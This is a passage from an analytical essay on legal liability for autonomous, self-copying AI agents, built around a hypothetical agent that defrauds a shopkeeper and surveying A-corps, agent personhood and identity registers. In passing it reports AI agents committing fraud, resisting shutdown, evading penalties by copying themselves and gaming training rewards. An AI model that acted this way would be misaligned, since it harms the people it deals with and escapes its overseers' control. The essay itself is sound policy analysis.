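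He also warns that an owner could reduce his liability under agency law by supervising his software less, because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control he has over the agent. Heron did not supervise his software at all. The French rule on keepers creates the same incentive. A negligence claim avoids this incentive by treating the decision to give up control as part of the carelessness.

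All this assumes the shopkeeper can find him. In California she could sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order the host and the payment service to hand over their records, and French courts can also order disclosure. But if the records lead only to a cryptocurrency wallet, the search may end there. A lawyer could also easily cost more than 8,000 euros.

### The model's developer and the harness's authors

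The shopkeeper could find these defendants more easily, but she would have trouble proving her case. In France, she would have to show that the developer was careless in training or publishing the model, and that more care would have prevented the fraud. The developer would answer that millions of people use the model honestly, that Heron chose the goal, and that nobody can recall published weights.

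Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that ordinary tort law can handle most such questions with modest changes. He compares causation here to causation in medical malpractice, where it may be unclear whether proper treatment would have cured the patient. Courts differ in how they treat those cases. Suppose an expert testifies that better training would have given a 30 percent chance of preventing the fraud. French courts can compensate a lost chance, so the shopkeeper might receive 30 percent of her loss, or 2,400 euros. California courts have refused to do this in malpractice cases and require proof that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Under that rule she would recover nothing with a 30 percent chance, but with a 60 percent chance she could recover her full loss if she also overcame the rule on pure economic loss.

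Herbosch also argues that courts should treat inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help some victims. An American manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was, but a victim who blames a product's design often has to show that a safer design was feasible. The change would not help the Sacramento shopkeeper, who suffered no injury or property damage.

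The people who wrote the harness have a stronger defence than the developer if they are volunteers who published general-purpose software. Their licence probably disclaims all liability. That disclaimer binds Heron but not the shopkeeper, who never agreed to it. She would still have to prove that publishing the harness was careless, which would be easier if they had advertised it as a way to make agents that nobody can stop.

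### The host and the payment service

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts customers' data is not liable for their illegal activity as long as it does not know about it, and it cannot be given a general duty to monitor them. Once it learns of a fraud, it must act quickly or lose this protection. The host therefore probably owes the first victim nothing. If she reports the fraud and the host leaves the copy running, the next victim has a much better claim, but would still have to show that national law makes the host liable.

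In the United States, a federal law, Section 230, prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of what someone else wrote. Judges have mostly applied this protection even to hosts that ignored a warning. It is an open question whether a self-directed copy counts as "someone else", but the host did not write the false offer.

The shopkeeper seems unlikely to recover her money from the payment service, since she authorised the payment herself. EU law makes payment companies refund unauthorised payments, and California's rules for bank transfers protect a bank that carried out its customer's genuine order. But if she paid by card, the card network's rules may let her get the payment reversed because the goods never arrived. If the seller's account is empty, the company that processed the seller's payments usually bears the loss. Her best chance of recovering the money may therefore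 depend on whether she paid by card, rather than on who was at fault.

### Whoever received the money

If the copy passed on its income, the shopkeeper could try to recover it from the recipient. In both places, a person who receives the proceeds of a fraud as a gift generally has to give them back, even if he did nothing wrong. Someone who gave fair value in good faith, such as a web designer whom the copy paid for a logo, can usually keep the money. The shopkeeper must trace her money to the recipient, which is easier on a public blockchain unless the copy used a mixer.

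California law is much harsher towards someone who knowingly receives stolen property, including property obtained by fraud. The victim can claim three times her loss, here 24,000 euros. A recipient might object that there was no theft because no human intended one, and courts have not yet addressed that argument. In this case, Heron takes no income, and the money sits in a wallet that only the copy has the key to.

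### The copy, and who owns it

The shopkeeper cannot sue the copy because the copy has no legal personality. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US law that Kolt quotes, "at present" treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

| Defendant | Likely result in France | Likely result in California |
|---|---|---|
| Heron | Liable for carelessness, if she can find him | Possibly liable in contract, if she can find him |
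| Model's developer | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Harness's authors | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
| Host | Not liable before a warning | Probably not liable, even after one |
| Payment service | May bear the loss of a card payment | May bear the loss of a card payment |
| Recipient of the money | Must usually return a gift | Must usually return a gift, and may owe triple if he knew |
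| The copy | Cannot be sued | Cannot be sued |

Kolt suggests allocating liability by who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. This is sensible, but here the two tests point to different parties. Heron could most easily have prevented the fraud, by not releasing the agent or by keeping a way to stop it, but he may have no money. The developer probably has money but cannot withdraw the model. The host can pay, but it can delete the copy only after somebody tells it what the copy is doing.

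Another approach is to assign the copy an owner and make the owner responsible. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns an agent that another agent creates without human instructions. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, disagrees, partly because people could avoid tax by having ownerless agents work for them. He proposes using old property rules such as accession, which gives a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected to. Under accession, a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf. Heron would likewise own the copy, along with its profits and liabilities, if someone could trace it to him. Fagan adds that the law could hold a creator liable without proof of fault (strict liability), even for a loss of control that the creator could not have foreseen.

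If nobody can trace the copy, Fagan would decide who owns it by where it is. On a private server that only one person or firm can use, it belongs to the server's owner. In a commercial cloud, it resembles a wild animal on open land and belongs to whoever captures it first, for example by decrypting it and taking control. He thinks a new owner would put a useful agent to work and pay its taxes. He proposes that governments or charities pay bounties for harmful agents that nobody wants.

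Accession works well in Heron's case, and it answers his point about the two generations between him and the fraud, since a farmer also owns the calf's calf. The rules for untraceable agents are less convincing, because an elk can only be in one place, while someone who captures one copy of a program has no control over the others. If the captor takes on the copy's debts, nobody will want to capture one that holds $500 and owes 8,000 euros. If the captor does not, the shopkeeper gains nothing from the capture.

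The private-server rule could also hold the wrong person responsible. If a worm like the Toronto prototype copied itself onto the shopkeeper's office computer, she would become the worm's owner. Fagan points out that she could switch the machine off and that insurance could cover the cost, but she may not know the worm is there. A fairer rule would make her responsible only after she learns of it, as the Digital Services Act does with hosts.

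### Is it impossible to hold anyone responsible?

*The Accountability Horizon* offers a mathematical proof that, in some groups of people and AI agents, no fair way of assigning responsibility exists. By fair it means that four conditions hold:

1. Nobody is responsible for an outcome that they did not help to cause.
2. Nobody's share of responsibility exceeds the probability with which they could have predicted the outcome.
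3. At least one person or agent has a share that is not trivial.
4. The shares add up to 100 percent.

The proof applies only when people and AI agents form a feedback loop, in which each one's behaviour affects the next and eventually affects the first again. It also requires a measure of autonomy, *A*. An AI agent's autonomy is how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's, with each scored from 0 to 1. If the loop contains several AI agents, *A* is the lowest of their scores.

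The proof derives that nobody in the loop can predict certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second condition, nobody's share can exceed that either. In a loop of *n* members, the shares can therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), which is less than 100 percent whenever

*A* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for a loop of two and 0.9 for a loop of ten. In a loop of two, if an agent scores 0.9 for independent action and 0.8 for independent belief, *A* is 0.72. Each member can then bear at most 28 percent of the responsibility, which leaves 44 percent that nobody can bear.

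The proof makes four further assumptions. Each AI agent's behaviour must be a mixture of what a human would choose and what the agent would choose by itself. Anyone who affects an outcome must have some ability to predict it, and vice versa. The feedback must settle into a stable state, and the network of who influences whom must stay fixed.

The impossibility result does not cover Heron's case. He left, so he and the agent are not in a loop, and *The Accountability Horizon* accepts that the impossibility does not arise without a loop, however autonomous the agent is. The copy and the shopkeeper did form a loop of two while they negotiated. But the proof then needs an outcome that nobody outside the loop affected, and Heron affected this one by releasing the agent and giving it its goal. The proof infers that such an outcome always exists because outsiders cannot change the rules by which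 the loop's members behave. But outsiders can still affect the outcome by sending something into the loop, as anyone who writes an agent's instructions does. The network is not fixed either, since the agent keeps adding copies to it.

The second condition has a more basic problem. Suppose a drunk driver kills someone on a trip where the chance of doing so was 1 in 10,000. Under this condition he could bear at most 0.01 percent of the responsibility, and since nobody else could have predicted the death much better, most of the responsibility would belong to no one, even though no AI was involved. The law blames the driver because he took a risk he should not have taken, whether or not the death was likely.

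When several people cause one indivisible harm, courts can also often make any one of them pay all of the compensation and let that person recover contributions from the others, so the shares do not have to add up to 100 percent. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions this rule as a precedent for sharing responsibility when the paper's own conditions cannot hold. The paper's computer experiments, on 3,000 randomly generated groups, confirm only that its mathematics is consistent. The shopkeeper's real difficulties are that Heron is hidden and that the law in some places does not protect her kind of loss.

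### Strict liability, insurance and a fund

Legislators could make anyone who releases a self-copying, self-funding agent strictly liable for all the harm that it and its descendants do, including pure economic loss. The shopkeeper would then not have to prove that Heron was careless, and Heron could not benefit from failing to check what the agent was doing. This would also be fair, because Heron alone chose to create the risk. The rule should apply to the person who starts such an agent without a reliable way to stop it. Applying it to everyone who publishes a model or harness would discourage a great deal of harmless software.

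Strict liability does not deter people who have little to lose. Suppose that a release has a 1 percent chance of causing a million euros of harm, an average harm of 10,000 euros. If Heron has only 20,000 euros in savings, he can lose no more than that, so his average cost is 200 euros. If the chance that anyone identifies him is also only one in four, his average cost falls to 50 euros. He might then release the agent for a very small expected profit.

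Compulsory insurance would deal with the first problem. An insurer would have to charge at least 10,000 euros to cover such a release, more than twenty times what Heron gave his agent, and would probably insist on a way to switch the agent off. Many people would then decide not to release one, which is the right result if the agent cannot earn enough to cover the harm it is likely to do. But copies tend to share the same flaws. If 10,000 copies each cheated one shopkeeper of 8,000 euros, the claims would come to 80 million euros, and insurers might refuse to cover self-copying agents at any price. Companies that sell supervised agents in known numbers are easier to insure. Heron, who is hiding, would not buy insurance unless hosts refused to run uninsured agents.

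A compensation fund could pay victims when nobody can find the person responsible. EU motor insurance law provides a model. It requires drivers to have insurance and each member state to have a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified drivers. A fund for ownerless agents could collect a small levy from hosts and payment services, charging more to those whose customers cause more claims. With a flat rate, careful companies would pay for careless ones, and the fund would do nothing to prevent harm.

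A fund could also attract false claims, as the road-accident schemes show. EU law lets member states refuse to pay for property damage caused by an unidentified vehicle, because people could otherwise damage their own cars and blame a driver who never existed. Someone could similarly release an agent, let it "defraud" him and claim the money back from the fund. The fund would need evidence such as payment records and the host's logs, and it might have to cap claims or make victims bear the first few hundred euros.

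The best arrangement would probably be strict liability for people like Heron, compulsory insurance for companies that sell self-copying agents, and a limited fund for victims who cannot find anyone to sue. When the fund pays a victim, it should take over her claim. It could then combine the claims of a thousand shopkeepers and spend far more on looking for Heron than any one of them could afford.

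## Giving agents a legal personality: the algorithmic corporation and its critics

The shopkeeper could not sue the copy that cheated her because it had no legal personality, but legislators could give it one. Companies, trusts and states already have one, and some researchers want AI agents to have a similar status. Their proposals differ on whether a human must own the agent and whether anyone else stays liable once a victim can sue it.

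### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal and begins with an imaginary case. An AI assistant offers to speed up a woman's home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends small open-weight models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents tell her that her home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small models no longer exist, the other systems report that they stayed within their instructions, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection.

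Arbel and colleagues define the thin identity problem as finding the human behind such an act. The thick identity problem is finding the AI itself, meaning a lasting entity with coherent goals that the law can usefully punish or reward. This is harder because AIs can copy themselves, merge and disappear, and several different models may act as one.

Arbel and colleagues argue that solving the thin problem would not be enough. If a Walmart employee commits a murder at work, the law may hold Walmart liable for encouraging or ignoring the danger, but it also punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented the crime. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that no person reviews. They claim only that a system that looks for the easiest route to its goal will change its route when the law makes that route harder, not that the system would suffer from a fine.

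The fine has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If the other twin does not care about her sister, punishing the wrong twin deters nobody. If the twins care only about their joint success, punishing one is also useless, because she will confess to everything while her sister keeps the money. Copies of a model might resemble either pair. In 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, models that already resisted being shut down did so more often after reading that no other copy of them existed. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the models may have been reacting to a dramatic prompt, so this is weak evidence about which copies to treat as one agent.

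### A company that AIs run

Their solution, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, leaves that question to the AIs. People whose names are on record would own the company, and AIs would run it. The owner would give an AI manager a secret digital key, and the manager could issue narrower permissions to other AIs, such as authority to spend up to $100. Every act would carry a signature that outsiders could check.

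Anything an AI did with a valid signature would count as the company's own act. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee went far beyond his job, but an A-corp could not, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside it.

Owners would have limited liability, so they could normally lose only what they had invested. A court could still make an owner pay personally if she had underfunded the company, mixed its money with her own or used it to conceal fraud. She would also be liable for harm that she ordered or carelessly caused. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability partly because it would encourage people to use the form, and they would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

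If Heron had released his agent as an A-corp, the shopkeeper could have identified the company, sued it and traced it to him. That would have removed her biggest obstacle. But she would have recovered her 8,000 euros from the company only if it still had the money.

### Do shared assets produce shared goals?

Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corp to solve the thick problem by itself. Almost any goal requires resources, and an AI cannot run without computing power. If AIs can hold resources only through A-corps, an AI manager has a reason to protect its company's assets. It will give full control only to AIs it is confident share its goals, because any other AI might spend the money on something else or commit a crime that the company must pay for.

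AIs whose goals differ from the manager's could still do limited work. A manager trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul might let an AI that prefers Copenhagen compare taxi prices, but would not let it buy the ticket. Managers will sometimes misjudge which AIs to trust, and their companies will run out of money. The companies whose AIs work towards the same goals will survive, so the law can treat each company as a single agent without knowing how many AIs it contains.

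This is a reasonable explanation of why anyone guards a bank account, but nobody has shown that AIs would organise themselves this way. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as legal penalties change. That supports their claim that AIs respond to incentives, but it does not show that AIs can tell which other AIs share their goals, which the proposal depends on. Selection can also be slow, as human companies survive for decades with executives who quietly serve themselves. Each failed A-corp might leave unpaid victims.

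A company can also be coherent and dishonest, since all its AIs might agree that fraud is the best way to earn money. Arbel and colleagues reply that the company would risk losing its assets, but this threat is weak if the company, like Heron, has little to lose.

Suppose an A-corp has 500 euros of its own and can make 8,000 euros from a fraud that investigators detect one time in ten. If caught, it must return the money and pay a fine, but it can lose only its own 500 euros. It can therefore expect to gain 7,150 euros, however large the fine (0.9 × 8,000 − 0.1 × 500). A company with a profitable future has more to lose, because a court could dissolve it, so the law would deter new and failing companies least.

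Courts can sometimes hold the owner of an underfunded company personally liable, but this can be hard, as a case Arbel and colleagues cite shows. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York taxi ran over a pedestrian. Its owner had divided his business among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court held that thin funding alone did not make him personally liable. Someone with a thousand agents could divide them among a thousand A-corps in the same way. Arbel and colleagues expect registration costs to discourage this, and they want courts to tolerate it less. Their proposal therefore needs a minimum level of funding or insurance that the law does not now require.

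The owner can also weaken the incentive by taking money out. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an owner whose AI has its own goals might withdraw everything as dividends and close the company. They suggest that she might instead pay her AIs a kind of salary by letting them spend some of the money however they liked. She might do so if it made them work better, but an owner would usually prefer an AI that wanted nothing for itself, and developers try to build such AIs. If they succeed, the AI has no separate goals for the law to influence, and an ordinary company would be enough. If they fail, the owner has good reason to keep the AI away from the money meant to give it an incentive to behave well.

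Replacing the AI weakens deterrence. The company keeps its debts when a new model takes over, so a victim still has someone to sue, which is an advantage over suing a copy that no longer exists. But if a model expects its owner to replace it within six months and a lawsuit takes two years, it can expect the penalty to fall on its successor. Human executives also leave before anyone sues, but a court can pursue them personally, whereas a retired model would have no legal existence outside the company. The threat of a penalty works only if the model cares what happens to the company after its replacement. Arbel and colleagues think selection will favour AIs that do, but the owner chooses the models and may care more about this year's profit.

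Finally, Arbel and colleagues concede that voluntary adoption would not bring in every agent. A pedestrian cannot choose which AI-driven car hits her, dishonest agents will present false credentials, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They want the law eventually to require AIs that take significant actions in public to act through A-corps, and to require businesses to check that they do.

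An unregistered agent would then have trouble buying computing power, and they compare a stolen model with no computing power to DNA in a test tube. This would inconvenience an agent like Heron's, which rents its servers, but it would not stop a worm like the Toronto prototype, which steals its computing power. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* accepts that the A-corp would help to govern groups of agents but finds "some holes" in it, and concludes that the law must still consider the user's liability.

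### Duties fitted to a purpose

An A-corp always has a human owner, so it cannot cover an agent that has none. Leibo and colleagues start from these ownerless agents. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a community assigns for a purpose, and they think it can assign some without the others. An agent could make contracts and be sued without having a vote or a claim to humane treatment.

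Leibo and colleagues take their main precedent from the law of the sea. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner hides behind foreign companies, so courts let a victim sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, the court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017 to recognise the local Māori people's relationship to it as an ancestor. That status mainly gives other people duties towards the river. An ownerless agent that causes harm needs only the kind of legal personality a ship has, which gives a victim something to collect from.

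A ship, however, is in one harbour at a time, and the harbour authorities can hold it there. Heron's copy kept its money in a wallet that only it had the key to. A court could declare the money forfeit but could not move it without help from an exchange or the company hosting the copy. If that company can hand over the key, it can probably also delete the copy, so the court could get most of what it needs by ordering the company to act. Legal personality would add a formal procedure for dividing the money among the victims.

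Leibo and colleagues consider the simpler rule that every agent must have a responsible human sponsor. They think it would fail because owners die or hide, and those who are found may argue that they did not foresee what the agent did. Death is the least serious of these problems. When a company's owner dies, her shares pass to her heirs, or to the state if she has none, and the same could happen with an A-corp. Hidden owners are a much stronger reason to treat the agent itself as the defendant.

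The agent can also evade a penalty by copying itself and restarting under a new name, as dishonest directors do when they close an indebted company and open another. Leibo and colleagues outline two responses. One gives each agent a permanent identity, requires a financial stake and punishes only the agent at fault. The other defines an agent by its relationships, so its supervisor, its peers and the copies descended from it may also face restrictions.

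The second approach suits software better than it would suit people. It would be unjust to punish a man for his brother's fraud, but suspending copies that run the same instructions is a sensible precaution. Suspension would still hurt the customers of copies that had done nothing wrong. If other agents relied on one of these copies to settle disputes or direct payments, suspending it might do more damage than the original fraud.

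### Rights in exchange for obligations

Qu and colleagues suggest giving self-sovereign agents legal personality only for limited purposes, with assets that a court could seize, while the people who enabled them remain liable. They warn that full personhood could let people avoid paying for harm by blaming the agent. Their proposal avoids much of this danger because it adds the agent as a defendant without replacing anyone. If Heron's agent has 500 euros, the shopkeeper can take it and still pursue Heron for the other 7,500.

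In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says*, Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, sets aside whether AI is conscious and defends personhood as an "administrative convenience". He asks which rights and obligations people would be willing to offer and agents would find worth accepting. He expects agents to take part in society destructively unless people find such terms.

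He reasons that someone must trace the harm to an agent, find the hardware it runs on and have the power to force a shutdown before a harmful agent can be switched off. An agent might run in a country that refuses to cooperate, or on thousands of hijacked machines. In either case, offering it a reason to behave may work better than threatening it.

The same obstacles make the bargain difficult to enforce. A company keeps its side partly because courts can seize its property. An agent that nobody can find could accept the right to own property and still break the law under another name. The offer is most useful to an agent that could earn a good living honestly if it could sign contracts or open an account, and is of little use to one that earns more from fraud.

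Bargaining with agents is also odd because someone else can set their preferences. A developer could train them to demand more before they cooperate, or to accept almost nothing. If legislators offered rights to agents that would otherwise cause trouble, they would reward whoever built the most troublesome ones. Legislators should therefore base the terms on what protects people, and consider the agents' preferences only to predict which terms will work.

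### The liability shield

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant made the classic case against AI personhood in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that legislators could make an AI system a legal person, since companies already are legal persons. But they argue that this would be a mistake, because people could use the system's legal status to avoid liability, and the system itself could violate people's rights and no one could hold it to account. They consider the benefits uncertain, since nobody has shown that an AI system has interests that personhood would protect.

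A separate legal person can shield its creators from its debts, as happened with the International Tin Council. Governments set up the council to support the price of tin. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and traders hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the creditors could not recover from the member governments, because the council was a separate legal person and the debts were its own. The governments later settled for a fraction of the claims. A shopkeeper dealing with an AI company would be in a much weaker position than those well-advised banks.

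The argument became a public controversy in Europe. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, among other options, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission opposing the idea. They said it rested on an exaggerated view of what robots could do and the false claim that liability would otherwise be impossible to prove.

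The letter then rejected each legal model that the Parliament might use. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire human rights, such as the rights to dignity and pay. The company model assumes that humans represent and direct the company, which would not be true of an autonomous robot. A trust would still need a human trustee, who would be ultimately responsible.

The first objection remains sound, and none of the proposals above treats an agent as a natural person. The second now looks weaker, because the A-corp proposal deliberately drops the assumption that humans direct a company. The letter's claim about ability is the most outdated, because its signatories were thinking of the robots of 2018, not agents that could coordinate an attack on another company.

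The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and an expert group it had appointed advised against a separate personality for AI in 2019, as *Operational Agency* (2026) notes. The Parliament itself said in 2020 that AI systems did not need one. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports the scholar Baeyaert's view that the law should recognise AI only in limited, field-specific ways and leave final liability with humans.

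Later critics also raise a practical objection. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) warns that victims could be left to sue AI systems that own nothing, while the companies that profit from AI lose their incentive to make it safe. It acknowledges that compulsory insurance or human oversight could prevent this, but predicts that these safeguards would require substantially restructuring the law.

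Critics also speak of responsibility laundering, which concerns blame more than money. A company makes a decision through an agent, then presents the agent as the decision-maker when harm results. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been legal persons, OpenAI could have paid their fines and announced that the wrongdoers had been punished. This would have drawn attention away from the company's choice to resume the tests after its earlier warnings, and even a fully compensated victim might reasonably object to that.

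A popular but much less persuasive argument against personhood holds that nothing can have legal status without consciousness. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) replies that companies and states have legal status without consciousness, because the status serves practical purposes such as organising liability. This refutes the argument, but it doesn't answer Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who worry that legal personality for agents would work badly in practice.

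The strength of their objection depends on the terms of the proposal. An A-corp would shield its owner about as much as an ordinary company does, and its owner would be easier to find than many company owners are now. Benedict (2025) points out in *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* that layers of code and anonymous blockchain accounts may conceal owners even without legal personhood. The objection is strongest against limited liability for someone who releases a self-copying agent with no way to stop it, since there is little reason to subsidise that risk by capping her losses.

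Lynn LoPucki, a law professor whose work Arbel and colleagues discuss, wants to ban algorithms from running businesses. He argues that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime, and that they could move to whichever jurisdiction regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that large markets could exclude unregistered AIs, but excluding them would require the same enforcement as a ban. Their approach is still preferable because some businesses run by AI would be useful, and a ban would prevent those without stopping criminals.

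A-corps might also become rich. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could tax them and redistribute the money, and that people would still have the vote. That is true, but wealthy companies already influence how people vote and what legislatures do, so a government that wants to tax A-corps heavily should start before they own much of the economy.

### States that have ruled it out

At least three American states have passed laws against AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from recognising AI as a legal person. These laws are in force, and they are aimed at rivers as much as at software. Utah's list includes bodies of water and plants, so it would also rule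 out legal personhood for a river like the Whanganui.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, goes further. It would declare AI systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or serving as company officers, and make their owners and users responsible for the harm they cause. The bill went to a House committee and will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature passes it first. A similar bill in Missouri did not pass in 2025.

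The laws already in force may not affect A-corps much. In an A-corp, the legal person is the company, and the AI only manages it, so a court in Idaho could recognise the company without granting personhood to any AI. Ohio's bill would be a more serious obstacle because it covers who may run a company. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, already requires directors to be natural persons.

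Other business forms are more flexible. Arbel and colleagues cite Shawn Bayern, a law professor who argues that existing law already lets software control a company if the founders write its governing agreement that way. Wyoming and Tennessee legally recognise organisations whose members govern them through code. A state can therefore deny that AI is a person and still have companies run by AI, with less disclosure of ownership than an A-corp would require.

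The bans prevent one liability shield, since nobody can argue in those states' courts that the AI is the proper defendant. They do not help a victim find a hidden owner, and if there is no owner, they leave her with nobody to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) accepts a similar limit. Its scheme attaches every obligation to an existing legal person, even for agents that other agents create, and it would not register an agent without an owner. That is a good rule for businesses willing to follow it, but Heron would not have applied to register.

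### Someone to sue

Legal personality can give a victim a defendant that outlasts any single copy of the agent. It can also keep the defendant's money separate from everyone else's and, if the law requires enough funding, get the victim paid. These benefits do not depend on a theory of machine minds, and none requires the court to ask why the agent was trying to earn money.

A public record of who owns an A-corp shows who profits from the company, but it may reveal very little about who made the company willing to cheat. Arbel and colleagues expect the company's goals to match those of its AI managers. Those goals, like any agent's, have mixed origins, and in their account no person fully controls the mixture.

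Even if the A-corp that sold the nonexistent coffee machines pays the shopkeeper in full, preventing another fraud requires action against a different party depending on what caused this one. If Heron's instruction to "keep earning" caused it, he can give the same instruction to another company. If the model's training caused it, every company using that model has the same fault. If the AI manager came to prefer fraud after months of competing with dishonest rivals, replacing it may achieve little while those rivals remain.

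*Operational Agency* proposes giving courts a structured way to use evidence about an AI system to trace liability to the people whose choices the system carried out. This addresses the origin of the goal, which legal personality leaves out. However, a court still has to find those people, and some of the goal may not come from anyone's choice. The two approaches can work together if suing the agent never prevents a victim from suing the people behind it.

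## Registers that tie an agent to someone responsible

A court cannot act against the people behind an agent until someone identifies them. The shopkeeper in Lyon knew only that a "wholesaler" had taken her money. Under several proposals, every agent would have an identifier, much as every car has a number plate, and a registrar would record who is responsible for the agent.

### From issue to revocation

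Suppose Heron had registered his agent. He would first prove his identity to the registrar. The agent's software would then create two linked numbers, a private key that the agent keeps secret and a public key that anyone may see. The registrar would sign a digital certificate stating which agent the public key belongs to (say, agent 4071), what that agent may do, and when the certificate expires.

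The agent has to prove its identity each time it deals with somebody. A hosting company sends it a random number, the agent signs the number with its private key, and the company checks the signature against the agent's public key. Someone who recorded the exchange could not reuse it, because the next random number will be different. Many agents now use a weaker method, the simple access keys and tokens that people give them. *Back to the Future*, a post by the US government's standards agency, NIST, warns that these work for anyone who gets hold of them.

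The certificate doesn't have to include Heron's name. The shopkeeper would see only a number, and if the coffee machines never arrived, she could ask a court to make the registrar disclose who was behind it.

After a fraud, the registrar can revoke the certificate. It can publish a list of cancelled certificates for services to check, or issue certificates that expire quickly and refuse to renew them. If certificates last 30 days and a host never checks the list, a revoked agent can keep using that host for up to 30 days. One-hour certificates would cut this to an hour, but a million agents would then need 24 million renewals a day, and an hour-long outage at the registrar would leave them all without valid certificates. Revocation lets others know to stop dealing with the agent, but doesn't shut it down.

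### Agents with and without users

Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, proposed a scheme of this kind in September 2026. He thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable and opposes banning them outright, so he wants people to be able to tell which agent did what and who answers for it. Each agent would have one permanent identifier, like an American's Social Security number.

Ball would tie an agent that has a human user to that person, who would also need a unique identifier. If Ball's own agent ordered a product, everyone involved in the sale could see that the agent was his. An agent with no user would have a different kind of identifier. It could trade as long as it obeyed the law, but if it committed crimes, businesses would blacklist it and the authorities could freeze its assets. Ball hopes that access to the legal economy would give such agents a reason to behave.

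Ball would restrict access to property and physical equipment even for law-abiding agents without users, because he does not want them to buy up and bulldoze the houses on his block. An agent that could operate a bulldozer would still need a responsible human before it was allowed to. This rule should be easier to enforce than a general blacklist, since a bulldozer's owner can decide what software may control it.

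Ball also wants to protect anonymous speech for people. The system could confirm that a human had created a social media account without revealing which human. He would not extend anonymity to someone who rents large amounts of computing power or orders synthetic DNA. This distinction is sensible, but it is unclear whether anonymity should cover the owner of an agent that publishes something, as in the case of the post attacking the matplotlib volunteer. The post was speech, but an agent wrote it, and Ball wants people to answer for their agents.

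He concedes that nobody is close to building such a system. He doubts that the US government could lead the work, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes, and suggests that a company or non-profit that does not yet exist might do better.

### Penalising a whole family of models

Ball also considers attaching the identifier to an agent's model or model family. If a self-sovereign agent committed a crime, businesses everywhere would then refuse all self-sovereign agents running on the same model. He offers this partly as a thought experiment and says the threshold would probably have to be much higher than one crime.

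A collective penalty has some appeal, because an agent can escape a bad record by starting a copy under a new identifier but may find it harder to change its model. Ball adds that AI agents will soon do most of the research at AI companies, and that a collective penalty would give them a reason to make their successors behave well. That works only if the agents care what happens to their successors, and the evidence that models care even about their own copies is weak.

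Counting crimes would also penalise popular models. Suppose one agent in 10,000 commits a fraud each year, whichever model it uses. A model with 100,000 agents would produce about ten frauds a year, and a model with 1,000 agents one every ten years. With a threshold of five frauds a year, businesses would soon blacklist the popular model and almost never blacklist the other, though their agents are equally honest. A threshold based on the rate of fraud would be fairer, but someone could lower a model's rate by registering thousands of idle agents. A competitor could also run the model and commit crimes on purpose to get it blacklisted.

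Penalizing an entire model family makes sense when there is evidence that the model itself is at fault. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI withdrew a whole family of models, and it later found that their training had sometimes rewarded cheating. But if an owner's instruction caused a fraud, blacklisting the model would hurt people who rely on honest agents that run on it. The penalty should therefore usually fall on the individual agent and any copies that share its instructions.

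### Copies entered under their parents

A register also has to keep up with agents that copy themselves. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, a system that enters each copy in the register under the agent that made it, before the copy does anything. Every entry leads back to one responsible person or company.

That person decides in advance how many copies the agent may make, how many generations of copies there may be, which models and hosts they may use and how much they may spend. A copy cannot have wider permissions than its parent. Before the agent or a copy acts, software checks the action against these rules and allows it, refuses it or refers it to the responsible person.

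The number of requests a responsible person can review limits how many copies of an agent she can supervise. If she can properly consider 60 requests a day and each copy sends her two, she can supervise 30 copies. A population that starts with one agent and doubles daily will pass that number in five days. The proposal therefore sets one limit on requests for the whole group, however many copies it contains. If requests exceed the limit, the software narrows what the group may do or suspends further copying until she has caught up. An agent cannot approve requests from its own copies, because the group would then be supervising itself.

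This limits replication to what people have time to approve, which is a good idea as long as they actually consider each request. A person who clicked "approve" every five seconds could clear 5,760 requests in an eight-hour day, enough for 2,880 copies. NIST warns that agents which ask for permission too often teach people to approve without thinking. The limit should therefore reflect how many requests a person can understand, and an auditor could test this by including a few that the person ought to refuse.

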